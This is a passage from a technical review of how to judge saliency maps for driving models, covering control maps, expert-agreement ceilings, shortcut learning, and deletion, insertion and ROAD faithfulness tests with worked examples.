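The cosine scores rise as the network becomes more specialised in driving, and Hwu and colleagues concluded that its maps resemble gaze more closely as it does. But maps from a network with random weights get 69% of the driving network's score, and DeepGaze II, which contains no information about the driving network, matches that score. Similarity to gaze therefore can't show that a map describes the driving network.

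The Spearman column doesn't support the conclusion, since random weights score higher in it than the driving network. Its values, one of which is 857, can't be correlation coefficients, because those lie between −1 and 1. The paper suggests that ranks are poorly suited to the diffuse outlines in its maps, but that wouldn't explain values outside this range.

The cosine values also look odd. A uniformly grey map can serve as another control. If the gaze map is a single round spot with the blur that Palazzi and colleagues describe, in a frame of 1,920 × 1,080 pixels, its estimated cosine similarity with the grey map is about 0.035, and more gaze points elsewhere in the frame would raise it. So either all five kinds of map typically scored lower than the grey map, or this column also contains an error.

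One result is harder to explain with the controls. The driving network's maps were slightly closer to gaze when the driver was attentive (0.01337) than when inattentive (0.01297), while every other method showed the opposite. One would expect this if the driving training had shifted the maps towards things that matter for driving. But the difference is only 3%. The paper reports it as statistically significant, but neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so the 56,266 frames contain far fewer independent observations.

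The study did not include a centre blob or average gaze map as a control, which is a serious gap because the average map does so well on this dataset. It also could not have measured agreement between drivers, because each DR(eye)VE recording contains only one driver's gaze, as *Understanding and Modeling the Effects of Task and Context on Drivers' Gaze* (2023) explains.

### Artificial gaze that people prefer to real gaze

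Ratings need controls as much as calculated scores do. The test in *From Scene to Object* (April 2026), mentioned earlier, used 60 heatmaps of real gaze as a control. Participants judged these and 60 heatmaps from DualGaze-VLM, a gaze predictor, each shown next to the road scene. They took 88% of DualGaze-VLM's heatmaps to be human, but only 56% of the real ones.

According to the paper's abstract, 88.22% of the evaluators perceived the heatmaps as authentic, but the figure is a share of judgements, not of people. Overall, the participants were right about a third of the time, which is worse than guessing. They evidently saw a difference between the two kinds of heatmap and mistook the artificial kind for the human one. The instructions may have contributed, because participants had to judge whether a heatmap fitted the logic of a real driver, and real drivers also glance at advertisements.

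People accepted 88% of DualGaze-VLM's heatmaps, even though it was not explaining any planner's decision. This sets a high baseline for studies that ask experts to approve saliency maps. If experts accept 85% of a planner's saliency maps, that figure alone is no evidence that the maps are related to the planner.

An earlier test by Palazzi and colleagues had a control that the 2026 test lacked. Fifty people with at least three years' driving experience watched videos that were sharp only where a heatmap was bright, and said whether the attention looked human. The heatmaps came from real gaze, a prediction network or the average gaze map, which served as the control in case people simply prefer a steady gaze. Participants identified the source correctly about 55% of the time.

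### Measuring the expert ceiling

The ceiling matters because experts disagree. In 2024, *Inconsistency between Human Observation and Deep Learning Models* compared saliency maps for CT scans of possible drowning victims with the markings of four annotators. For one network, the median overlap (IoU) with the four annotators was 0.42, 0.49, 0.50 and 0.52. A study with only one annotator could have reported any of these values as "agreement with experts".

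Researchers usually measure the ceiling by leaving out one expert, combining the marks of the rest, and scoring the omitted expert's marks against the combination. They repeat this for each expert and average the results. They should score the saliency map against the same reduced combinations, because comparing it with all the experts together would give the map's score and the ceiling different references.

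*Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* (2025) uses the leave-one-out method for gaze. Some of its figures show the ceiling as a range, with a higher upper limit based on all the observers. The ceiling also depends on the number of experts, since the combined judgements of ten experts usually predict an eleventh's better than one expert's would.

A second kind of ceiling comes from comparing a person with herself. *Compressed-domain visual saliency models* (2016) used gaze from each viewer's second viewing of the same video. For a dataset without second viewings, it compared the right eye with the left, which mostly measures eye-tracker error. In a driving study, an instructor could mark the same scenes again a few weeks later. If she agrees well with her earlier marks but poorly with her colleagues, the instructors probably disagree about what matters. Poor agreement with both probably means the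 question was unclear.

A chest X-ray benchmark published in 2022 is a good example of how to measure a ceiling. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart, and their outlines served as the reference. Three other radiologists then outlined the same findings. They knew which findings were present, so they only had to locate them. The researchers scored the second group's outlines and the saliency maps against the same reference.

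All seven attribution methods performed worse overall than the radiologists. The best combination, Grad-CAM with a DenseNet classifier, was on average 24% worse by IoU and 29% worse in the pointing game. The gap was widest for lung lesions, at 76% by IoU, and tended to be larger for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Attribution maps may have the same problem with small objects in driving scenes, such as distant traffic lights.

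Even the radiologists' highest average IoU for any finding was only 0.72, for enlarged hearts, so a map with an IoU of 0.65 there would have come close to matching them. A map can also score higher than the experts. For consolidation, a kind of dense area in the lung, Grad-CAM's IoU was more than twice the radiologists'. *DeepGaze II* (Kümmerer, Wallis and Bethge, 2016) describes one way this can happen with gaze. A person may look somewhere that the other people didn't, but that a model can still predict from the image.

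The benchmark's main comparison used human performance as an upper limit but had no fixed control map. This matters because a fixed map might find an enlarged heart quite well, since it is always in roughly the same place. Arun and colleagues included a fixed map, but their upper limit came from a network trained to locate the disease, not from a second group of doctors. A driving study should have both a fixed map and a human upper limit. One group of instructors could mark the scenes to provide the reference, and a second group could mark the same scenes with the same information about the car's action.

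### The position between control and ceiling

With both numbers, a researcher can report where the map lies between them:

position = (*S* − *C*) / (*E* − *C*),

where *S* is the map's agreement score, *C* the control's and *E* the experts'. A map no better than the control gets 0, and one that agrees with experts as well as they agree with one another gets 1. The formula also works for scores where lower is better, such as KL divergence, because both differences change sign.

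Kümmerer and colleagues used this ratio for gaze predictors, with a score based on the probability each model assigned to the places where people looked. Their control was a centre map. DeepGaze II covered 87% of the distance from that control to the ceiling, compared with 56% for its predecessor.

In the following constructed example, a researcher compares a planner's saliency maps with experts' marks in two kinds of scene:

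| Map | Ordinary driving | Yielding at junctions |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Edge detector | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Centre blob | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Every detected object | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Gaze predictor | 0.66 | 0.46 |
| Planner's saliency map | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| One expert against the others | 0.70 | 0.50 |

In ordinary driving, the planner's maps score higher than at junctions, but the centre blob scores nearly as well as they do, so the position is (0.58 − 0.55)/(0.70 − 0.55) = 0.20. At junctions, the strongest simple control highlights every object, and the position is (0.40 − 0.30)/(0.50 − 0.30) = 0.50. The maps therefore do better at junctions, despite their lower raw score. If the researcher had used the untrained network as her only control, the positions would have been 0.79 and 0.75, and the maps would have seemed slightly better in ordinary driving. This is a good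 reason to report the strongest simple control.

The gaze predictor is not used as the control in these calculations because it is trained to reach the ceiling. But it does better than the planner's maps in both columns without any information about the planner. A position close to 1 would therefore show that the maps are plausible, but not that they are faithful.

Results in *Human versus Computer Vision* (Sirotkina, 2026) show that the position also depends on the agreement score. Sirotkina tested gaze predictors on news photographs that nearly 3,000 people had viewed at home while their webcams tracked their gaze. Her score was the probability that a map ranks a place where someone looked above a comparison place, so 0.5 is chance. When the comparison places came from anywhere in the image, a centre blob used as the control scored 0.715, the predictor DeepGaze IIE scored 0.692, and a map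 of other viewers' gaze scored 0.735. On a scale where the control is 0 and other viewers' gaze is 1, the predictor's position is about −1.2.

The three scores were 0.502, 0.534 and 0.547 when the comparison points were places where people had looked in other images, which cancels the general tendency to look at the centre. The same predictor is now at about 0.7.

This correction suits gaze predictors better than saliency maps of a planner. Bylinskii and colleagues point out that the correction penalises any map with a bias towards the centre, and a planner may really depend on the road straight ahead. For a planner, it is safer to leave the score uncorrected and show the centre blob's score beside it.

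The ratio becomes unstable when the control is close to the ceiling. In Sirotkina's uncorrected scores, the two are only 0.02 apart, so a change of 0.01 in the map's score moves its position by 0.5. A paper should therefore report all three raw scores along with the position, and estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole drives instead of single frames.

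## Why experts can approve a map that misdescribes the model

When experts approve of a saliency map, it is tempting to conclude that the map is faithful. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The map highlights what experts consider important for this decision.
2. The model bases the decision on what experts consider important.
3. So the map highlights what the model bases the decision on.

An agreement score is evidence only that the map matches the experts' view. The further assumption that the model matches it too usually goes unstated.

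### How much one approval is worth

In a constructed example, a researcher gives a map even odds of being faithful. Experts approve 95% of faithful maps, but they also approve 85% of unfaithful ones, because most maps of road scenes highlight something sensible. After one approval, the probability that the map is faithful is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.85) ≈ 53%.

The experts' approval barely changes the probability that the map is faithful. If they approved only 20% of unfaithful maps, the same approval would raise that probability to 83%.

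| Unfaithful maps that experts approve | Probability of faithfulness after an approval | After a rejection |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 53% | 25% |
| 20% | 83% | 6% |

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a paper about language models, argues that any check on an explanation has to be able to refute it, since otherwise the check would count in favour of almost anything.

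Ten independent approvals at rates of 95% and 85% would raise the probability to 75%. Approvals from ten experts who look at the same map would raise it less, because the experts share much the same idea of what matters at a junction.

The 95% is also optimistic because it assumes the model uses sensible cues. Suppose the model relies on a shortcut, and experts approve only 10% of the faithful maps, because these show the shortcut, but 85% of the unfaithful ones. Approval would then lower the probability that a map is faithful from 50% to 11%.

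To estimate how often experts approve unfaithful maps, a researcher needs to show them unfaithful maps that look plausible. Experts would easily reject maps from a different scene, which would make them seem stricter than they are. A harder test is a map that highlights a sensible object in the right scene when a masking test indicates that the model ignores that object.

### Cues that occur together

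Suppose a car ahead was also braking in 950 of 1,000 recorded stops at red lights, and a model learned to react only to the brake lights. It stops correctly in those 950 cases. An expert would accept a map that highlights the traffic light, the car or both, since each is a good reason to stop. In the other 50 cases the model drives on, which would expose the problem. But a study of why the model braked would use only frames in which it braked, so it would leave out all 50.

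Real studies make similar selections. In *Demystify Deep-learning AI for Object Detection using Human Attention Data*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) compared a detector's saliency maps with people's gaze only on images where the detector had succeeded. That left 86 of 160 road scenes for vehicles and 68 of 160 for pedestrians and riders. This makes sense for comparing how people and a detector find the same object, but it removes the images where the detector's reliance on a bad cue would be most likely to show.

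Most planners learn by imitating recordings of human drivers. The recordings contain the drivers' actions but not their reasons, so a model can learn to rely on anything that regularly accompanied an action. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates this problem, known as causal confusion, with a model whose camera also sees the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes. The model learns to brake when the indicator is on. It reproduces the recordings almost perfectly but fails on the road, where no human driver brakes first to turn the indicator on. An identical model with the dashboard hidden has to learn to brake for a pedestrian in front of the car, and it drives well.

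The paper's experiments show the same pattern. When the researchers printed the previous action on the screen of the video game Pong, a model predicted the expert's moves better on held-out recordings but scored lower when it played. The paper also cites a driving test by Wang and colleagues in the game GTA V. A model that received the car's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one that didn't, but had about twice as many collisions (6.49 against 3.38) and interventions (2.94 against 1.30).

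Past positions are not in the image, so a heatmap for that last model would have to highlight something else, perhaps the car ahead, and an expert would probably approve the map.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) disputes the diagnosis, arguing that researchers have confused causality with covariate shift, where a model's own actions lead it into situations unlike those in the recordings. It proposes measuring that shift and correcting for it. The dispute matters more for training a better model than for reading heatmaps, because under either explanation, good predictions on recorded drives don't show which cues the model relies on.

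Researchers have tried many remedies for shortcut learning, but the problem remains. ChauffeurNet's designers, for example, withheld the car's past motion at random during training, according to *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025). *CausalVAD* (2026) gives an example close to the engineer's junction: if other cars brake mostly at intersections in the training data, a planner may learn to slow down for the intersection itself. It could then brake at empty intersections and react slowly to a braking car elsewhere. In November 2026, *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* still described shortcut learning as an open challenge for end-to-end driving. It added that nobody knows whether driving models with language abilities perform better because of causal reasoning or because of new shortcuts through language.

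Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CADET*, measured how far the current planner SparseDrive depends on irrelevant road users. They removed each detected road user from the planner's internal list and recorded how much the path changed. Separately, they rated whether that road user could physically affect the car, based on its position, speed, type and time to collision. Over 81 frames, relevant road users had 9.5 times as much influence as irrelevant ones on average, so SparseDrive mostly uses what an expert would use. In individual frames, however, the most influential irrelevant road user moved the path as much as a relevant one did. Because experts judge maps frame by frame, they would misjudge the maps for these frames.

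Ordinary accuracy figures don't reveal the problem either. When Guo and colleagues suppressed the irrelevant road users that SparseDrive relied on, the model's standard error measures changed by less than 0.1 metres.

### Coarse maps and maps of everything

An expert can approve a map because it is too coarse to show which of two nearby objects the model used. Suppose the traffic light appears just above the braking car in the image, and each cell of a Grad-CAM grid covers 32 × 32 pixels. The red lamp and the car's high-mounted brake light may fall in the same cell. The expert sees a bright spot over both and approves the map, whichever one the model used. To find out which it was, the engineer has to hide the lamp and the car separately.

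A map that highlights every visible object can also get an expert's approval, because it is certain to include whatever she had in mind. In a frame with a cyclist, a van, a traffic light and four parked cars, she could object that the map highlights too much, but raters tend to check that the important object is bright without checking that the parked cars are dark. Control maps can show how much agreement comes from this effect alone.

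Zhang and colleagues show how much an agreement score can vary while the model stays the same. They computed maps from different layers of the detector YOLOv5s and correlated them with people's gaze on road scenes. When people searched for vehicles, the average correlation was 0.46 for both the early layers (the backbone) and the later layers that combine features of different sizes (the neck). When people explained why a particular object was a vehicle, the average was 0.52 for the backbone and 0.58 for the neck.

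Zhang and colleagues use such differences to infer what the layers do, concluding, for instance, that the neck encodes the features that identify an object. This applies the argument from agreement to parts of a network. In the explanation task, a box on the screen marked the object, and the researchers made the saliency map for that same object. The human attention map and the saliency map would therefore both concentrate on the object even if people and the detector used different features of it.

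### Fitting maps to people's gaze

Researchers can also choose or adjust a method until people like its maps. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), which develops a scheme for grading written explanations, warns that treating plausibility as a mark of quality might encourage deception.

In 2023, Liu and colleagues tested what happens to faithfulness when maps become more human-like. They used the gaze maps described earlier, which came from 49 and 27 people and covered two sets of 160 road scenes from the BDD-100K dataset. The detectors were again YOLOv5s and Faster R-CNN. For comparison, they used two photo classifiers, ResNet-50 and Xception, with 144 photographs of things such as snails and harps.

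Deletion and insertion tests were first run on the gaze maps as if they were saliency maps. For the classifiers, the gaze maps were less faithful than Grad-CAM. For the detectors, they were more faithful than the gradient-based maps in most comparisons, although the participants knew nothing about how the detectors worked.

Liu and colleagues then built Human Attention-Guided XAI (HAG-XAI), which adjusts the FullGrad-CAM formula but leaves the network alone:

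1. Rescale the positive and negative gradients separately, and do the same with the activations. This takes four adjustable numbers.
2. Blur the gradients and the finished map. The width and strength of the two blurs are another four numbers.
3. For detectors, divide each object's map by its total, so that small objects count as much as large ones.
4. Tune the eight numbers until the maps match people's gaze as closely as possible.

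For the classifiers, the tuned maps matched gaze better but were slightly less faithful in every case except the insertion test on Xception. For the detectors, the correlation with gaze rose above 0.7 on scenes not used for tuning, and faithfulness also improved, except in the deletion test on Faster R-CNN. Liu and colleagues consider that test unreliable because Faster R-CNN's maps are so fragmented.

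Most of the improvement came from the blur:

| Detector and adjustment | Correlation with gaze | Deletion (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s, no adjustment | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.010 |
| YOLOv5s, blur only | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.081 |
| YOLOv5s, all adjustments | 0.69 | 0.57 | 0.084 |
| Faster R-CNN, no adjustment | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.056 |
| Faster R-CNN, blur only | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.132 |
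| Faster R-CNN, all adjustments | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.129 |

Liu and colleagues argue that people and detectors use similar features, that existing methods combine the gradients and activations badly, and that gaze can guide the search for a better combination. They have a good case, because the eight numbers tuned in their formula are the same for every image. The numbers can't reproduce a person's gaze on a particular scene, so the maps still depend on the detector's own gradients and activations. The tuned formula also carried over to 5,000 everyday photographs, where it scored 0.756 for deletion and 0.133 for insertion, slightly better than Grad-CAM's 0.741 and 0.109 and much better than FullGrad-CAM's scores.

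The task may explain much of this result, though. People searching for vehicles look at vehicles, and a vehicle detector has to respond to vehicles, so the missing premise is nearly true for this task. Blurring also turns scattered bright pixels into patches that cover whole objects, and removing a whole car will reduce almost any detector's confidence. Neither point applies to a planner, which may detect the cyclist but still plan its path from the car's past motion.

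Before the tuning, Liu and colleagues checked whether the individual FullGrad-CAM maps that agreed better with gaze were also more faithful. The numbers from this check are the most useful in the paper for anyone who judges single maps.

| Detector | Faithfulness test | Correlation between plausibility and faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | Insertion | 0.18 |
| YOLOv5s | Deletion | −0.03 |
| Faster R-CNN | Insertion | 0.09 |
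| Faster R-CNN | Deletion | −0.04 |

Both insertion correlations are statistically significant, and Liu and colleagues read them as a sign that more human-like maps tend to be more faithful. But even at the higher correlation, 0.18, plausibility accounts for only about 3% of the variation in faithfulness from image to image. An engineer who knows that a particular map matches people's gaze can therefore infer very little about whether that map is faithful.

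For YOLOv5s, the tuned maps agreed better with gaze on difficult images, where darkness, blur or reflections obscured a vehicle, than on easy ones (0.71 against 0.65). However, they were not significantly more faithful to the model on the difficult images.

Gaze can be a good source of ideas for improving a method, but Liu and colleagues could tell whether their idea worked only because they also ran faithfulness tests. The gaze scores rose for both classifiers and detectors, so they could not have shown that faithfulness had mostly fallen for one and risen for the other.

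### Training the model to attend to chosen objects

HAG-XAI changes the saliency map but not the model, so a car using the detector would behave exactly as before. Other methods train the model itself to attend to objects that people consider important, which can make a car drive better. Papers may describe both approaches as "human-guided attention".

Porres, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Guiding Attention in End-to-End Driving Models*, did this with CIL++, an end-to-end model that steers and accelerates from three camera images. During training, they minimised

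*L* = *L*_action + 10 · *L*_attention,

where *L*_action measures the difference from the expert's steering and acceleration, and *L*_attention is the KL divergence between the model's attention weights and a mask. The mask marks all nearby vehicles, pedestrians, traffic lights, signs, lane markings and road borders. It comes from the CARLA simulator's own labels and the researchers' assumptions about what a driver attends to, not from recorded gaze. The model needs the masks only during training.

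With 14 hours of training data, the model completed 79% of its routes in an unfamiliar simulated town, compared with 41% without the attention term. With 55 hours, it completed 73% with the term and 70% without it, a difference within the variation between runs, but it committed fewer infractions with the term. The term evidently helps most when data are scarce.

Porres and colleagues also found the new attention maps more intuitive. In one example, both versions of the model braked for a pedestrian, but only the guided version's map was easy to interpret. That map is weak evidence of what the guided model relies on, because the model was trained to make its attention weights resemble the mask. The maps show that the network can locate the marked classes of object, but not that its braking depends on the pedestrian, and the paper reports no faithfulness test. The guided model's better driving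 suggests that the training changed more than the maps, but the training may have improved driving only by teaching the network to recognise objects.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) separated these effects using images with a known shortcut. They placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added a cue that often indicated the right answer: a coloured square in the corner, a particular kind of background or a colour tint. They then trained image classifiers in several ways that used an outline of the clothing as the human reference.

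Some of the training methods penalised saliency outside the outline or rewarded maps that matched it. They raised the share of saliency on the clothing by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the cue no longer indicated the correct answer. Another method showed the network the clothing with everything else removed. It raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points, with smaller gains in plausibility. It worked best for squares and backgrounds, which can be cut away, and less well for a tint, which also covers the clothing.

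The improvement also depended on how the researchers computed the maps. They had guided training with plain gradient maps, and afterwards the gradient-based maps looked clearly better, while occlusion, LIME and SHAP maps of the same networks improved less. If a guided model looks sensible only in the kind of map used to train it, an engineer could take that as a warning that the training may mostly have changed the map.

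In one case with a coloured square, a combination of the methods made the network rely more on the clothing and shifted its maps towards the clothing as well, but the maps became less faithful by a masking-based score. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that the maps had changed more than the network's behaviour, so they no longer showed its remaining dependence on the square. They explain this with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Their images were small and artificial, and they acknowledge that shortcuts in real data may behave differently.

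### Faithful maps that experts reject

Experts can also reject a map that describes the model correctly. In the clothing experiment, a faithful map of an unguided network would highlight the coloured square. Anyone who didn't know about the shortcut might conclude that the attribution method was broken.

The path predictors that Makansi and colleagues studied in 2021 are an example from driving. A driver who forecasts where a pedestrian will walk considers the people around that pedestrian, and the predictors' designers said their models did too. Makansi and colleagues used Shapley values to measure how much each neighbour improved the forecast. To remove a neighbour, they cut its connection to the target in the model, so they needed no fill value. They kept the most helpful neighbour's score for each forecast and averaged these scores over the dataset.

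On two pedestrian and campus datasets and on the driving dataset nuScenes, this average was close to zero. A random person or vehicle copied in from elsewhere scored almost the same as a real neighbour. An expert would probably have rejected these scores, since sensible drivers pay attention to other road users.

But the scores described the models accurately. When the researchers removed all the neighbours from nuScenes, the average error of the predictor Trajectron++ stayed at 0.49. They also showed that their method could detect interaction. On recordings of basketball games, where players constantly react to one another, it gave neighbours substantial scores, and removing those neighbours raised the same predictor's error from 4.86 to 6.62.

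Makansi and colleagues note that a score near zero may mean that the model failed to learn how neighbours affect where people walk, not that neighbours have no effect. If an expert knows that the effect exists, a score near zero points to a fault in the model. The expert's knowledge is essential here for judging the model, not the map. If the researchers had looked for an attribution method whose maps experts liked, they might have found one that highlighted the neighbours and so hid the fault.

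Later work found that newer predictors do use neighbouring road users, but faithful maps of these predictors would still look odd. Jost and colleagues removed road users that people had labelled irrelevant, and the error changed by an average of 12.7% for one predictor and 17.0% for another. Removing those labelled relevant changed it by 61.7% and 72.7%, so the labels were broadly sensible. But a faithful map would have to give some credit to the road users labelled irrelevant.

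Disagreement between experts and a map is most useful when the researcher measures the model's dependence separately. Guo and colleagues did this in an artificial test with a simple planner that they had deliberately built to brake for mailboxes beside the road. For each object, they multiplied its influence on the path by its physical *irrelevance*:

score = influence × (1 − relevance).

Mailboxes had an average influence of 0.84 and a relevance of 0.06, which gives 0.84 × (1 − 0.06), or about 0.79. Pedestrians had an influence of 0.74 and a relevance of 0.82, which gives 0.74 × (1 − 0.82), or about 0.13. The full formula also accounts for whether the influence varies with the weather and time of day, and it never flags a clearly relevant object.

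The planner wrongly relied on 95% of the objects this score flagged. Flagging by influence alone was right only 34% of the time, because it also picked out pedestrians and cars the planner was right to react to. Flagging by irrelevance alone was right 19% of the time, because it picked out every tree the planner had correctly ignored.

The relevance rating comes from a formula, but an expert's marks could replace it, and sometimes should. For real traffic, the formula treats vehicles behind the car as irrelevant to its immediate path. A driving instructor would disagree if the car were about to change lanes.

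## Testing whether a map is faithful to the driving model

Guo and colleagues could check their mailbox planner easily because they had built it to brake for mailboxes. Nobody knows in advance what an ordinary driving model relies on, so an engineer has to change something in the network, the image or the scene and see whether the result fits the map. The main tests differ greatly in cost:

| Test | What the engineer changes | Cost |
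|---|---|---|
| Weight randomisation | The network's learned weights | A few extra maps per image |
| Deletion and insertion | Parts of the image, with a simple fill value | Usually tens of runs per map |
| ROAD | Parts of the image, with a fill value estimated from the surroundings | About the same number of runs, plus the filling |
| Planted cues | The training data | At least one newly trained model |
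| Edited scenes | Objects in a simulated street | Building each scene, then rendering it or driving through it |

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced the weights of trained photo classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, from the output back towards the image. After each step, they recomputed the map and compared it with the original. Randomising the weights destroys what the network has learned, so a map that describes the trained network should change. Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps did change, but guided backpropagation maps barely changed while only the layers nearest the output were random, so they could not explain how the classifier reached its answer.

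An engineer can apply the randomisation test to just one part of a driving model. If she randomises only the layers that steer the car or plan its path, VisualBackProp maps and XAI-Interpreter's detector heatmaps do not change, so both methods fail the test for those layers.

Failing the randomization test is strong evidence against a method, but passing shows at most that the map depends on the weights somehow. Random noise, redrawn each time, would also change completely. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder et al., 2023) showed that uninformative maps can easily score well. It also noted that strong activations in the lower layers tend to stay influential after the upper layers are randomized, so even a good map should change only partly. It concluded that the amount of change is a poor way to rank methods.

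### A deletion test, worked through

Deletion and insertion tests check the order in which a map ranks the parts of an image. For deletion, the engineer does the following:

1. Rank the parts of the image by their attributions.
2. Replace the highest-ranked share with the fill value, run the model and record the output.
3. Hide more of the image, in the map's order, until nothing is left.
4. Calculate the area under the curve of the recorded outputs.

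Insertion starts from a fully hidden image and restores the parts in the same order. A good map makes the output fall early in deletion and rise early in insertion, so a small deletion area and a large insertion area are better. (Liu and colleagues scored deletion the other way round, so that higher was better.)

In a constructed example, a model brakes at the junction with the red light. Map A highlights the rear of the car ahead. Map B highlights the traffic light and a waiting cyclist, and experts prefer it. The engineer scales the strength of braking so that it is 1 for the full image:

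| Share of the image hidden | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Map B | 1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Random order | 1 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.46 |

With straight lines between the points, the area for map A is 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1) = 0.30. For map B it is 0.25 × (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.3) = 0.55. Hiding the top quarter of map A removes 60% of the braking, compared with only 20% for map B. Map B, which experts prefer, does worse than a random order because it ranks the car ahead so low.

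This result favours map A, but it depends on how the model reacts to masked images. An image with a quarter of its area greyed out is unlike anything in the training data. The model may brake less because of the large grey block itself, even if the hidden car had no influence on its braking.

The engineer can test this by putting the same grey block into frames where the model brakes for a red light and there is no car ahead. If braking still falls by half, most of map A's early drop comes from the block. NVIDIA's engineers shifted the selected pixels sideways instead of replacing them with a fill value, but shifting also creates an unusual image.

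Insertion has the same problem in its first steps, when the input is a few patches on an otherwise blank canvas. A high output at that stage may depend on how the model responds to such images.

### Three attribution methods on three planners

Yang and colleagues ran both tests on 1,000 randomly chosen nuScenes samples. They compared their own two-stage search over six cameras with RISE and with EAGLE, which searches the regions greedily without grouping them first. All three methods used the same regions and masking.

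| Planner | Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Seconds per sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | RISE | 0.652 | 0.424 | 320 |
| BridgeAD | EAGLE | 0.813 | 0.151 | 1,289 |
| BridgeAD | Two-stage search | 0.769 | 0.210 | 268 |
| UniAD | RISE | 0.735 | 0.340 | 1,539 |
| UniAD | EAGLE | 0.876 | 0.153 | 6,361 |
| UniAD | Two-stage search | 0.776 | 0.154 | 1,270 |
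| GenAD | RISE | 0.594 | 0.252 | 203 |
| GenAD | EAGLE | 0.836 | 0.082 | 658 |
| GenAD | Two-stage search | 0.778 | 0.109 | 174 |

The two-stage search beat RISE in every comparison and was faster. Its lead in deletion is clear, since the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap for any planner. Its lead in insertion is less certain because those intervals overlap.

Yang and colleagues write that their method comes much closer to EAGLE than to RISE. This is true of most of the figures, but in UniAD's insertion test their method scored 0.04 above RISE and 0.10 below EAGLE. EAGLE scores better but is slow. It took an hour and three quarters for one UniAD sample, so 1,000 samples would take about 74 days if run one after another.

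The comparison also favours the two search methods because they look for regions that are sufficient and necessary for the path, which is nearly what insertion and deletion measure. RISE doesn't optimise either quantity. A test with a different fill value, or with real changes to the scene, would show how much of their lead over RISE remains.

### Measuring faithfulness and plausibility together

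*Comprehensive Evaluation of End-to-End Driving Model Explanations for Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhang, Deguchi and colleagues, 2024) measured both the plausibility and the faithfulness of the same maps. The Nagoya University team had earlier found that people preferred maps that score whole objects to maps that score pixels. But driving models take pixels as input, so the object-level maps might have been plausible without being faithful.

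The researchers used 500 two-frame clips with labels for three actions: accelerating, steering left and steering right. As in BDD-OIA, the labels record which actions were possible. They trained three networks on this task. LRCN-18 and LRCN-50 process each frame separately and then combine the results over time, while 3D-CNN processes both frames together.

The object-level maps came from hiding each vehicle, lane, pedestrian or traffic light in turn and measuring how much the prediction changed. The pixel-level maps came from Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and the plain gradient.

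The researchers tested faithfulness with a form of deletion. They hid the parts of the image that a map ranked highest, then used an F1 score to compare the network's new predicted actions with its original ones. Because objects vary in size, they compared the two kinds of map at equal shares of the image hidden, and fitted a smooth curve through the object-level results. They calculated the area under the curve only up to 60% masking, because hiding every object never covered more of the image than that.

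Five licensed drivers then rated the maps from 1 to 5, with at least three drivers for each case.

| Map | Area, LRCN-18 | Area, LRCN-50 | Area, 3D-CNN | Rating, LRCN-18 | Rating, LRCN-50 | Rating, 3D-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object-level | 30.94 | 40.01 | 33.41 | 4.20 | 3.52 | 3.82 |
| Integrated gradients | 32.01 | 42.18 | 38.97 | 3.31 | 2.74 | 3.17 |
| Grad-CAM | 41.10 | 47.30 | 38.64 | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.20 |
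| Plain gradient | 44.27 | 46.37 | 39.37 | 3.43 | 2.99 | 3.24 |

Smaller areas and higher ratings are better. The object-level maps scored best on both measures for all three networks. They beat the best pixel-level map on faithfulness by 1.07, 2.17 and 5.23 points of area, and on the ratings by 0.77, 0.53 and 0.58.

In a further test of plausibility, the drivers first saw only the parts of the image that a map ranked highest, then gradually saw more, and judged which actions were possible. The researchers compared these answers with the drivers' answers for the full image. The match was 74.6 to 75.7% with object-level maps and 71.9 to 73.9% with pixel-level maps, which is a small difference for a study with five participants.

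Zhang and colleagues say the results prove that the object-level maps are better, but the faithfulness test suits those maps unusually well. The mapping method scores an object by hiding it and measuring the change, and the test then does the same, as the researchers acknowledge. Masks of equal area can also damage the image unequally, since a box can hide an entire car while a pixel-level mask of the same size may leave pieces of it visible.

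The pixel-level maps give better evidence of how drivers' ratings relate to faithfulness, because none of them came from masking. Drivers rated the plain gradient highest of the three methods for every network, but it was the least faithful for two networks and the second least faithful for the other. Choosing among the three by drivers' ratings would therefore never have selected the most faithful method. For LRCN-50, integrated gradients produced the most faithful pixel-level maps but received the lowest rating.

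### ROAD and the pruned traffic-sign models

Rong, Leemann and colleagues introduced ROAD (Remove and Debias) in 2022 to make masked images look more natural. The engineer hides pixels in the map's order, replaces each with an estimate from its neighbours plus a little noise, and records the network's accuracy over a set of test images. An older test, ROAR, retrains the network on masked images so that the masked test images resemble its training data, but this takes far more computation and tests a different network from the one in the car.

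A steep fall in accuracy under ROAD is better evidence that a map is faithful than a steep fall with grey patches, because the filled holes are less conspicuous. But the fill can also restore what the engineer tried to remove. If she hides a few pixels in the middle of a red lamp, ROAD fills them with red from the neighbouring pixels, and a map that correctly marked the lamp may seem unfaithful. Filling a large hole still produces a smooth patch that a camera would rarely record.

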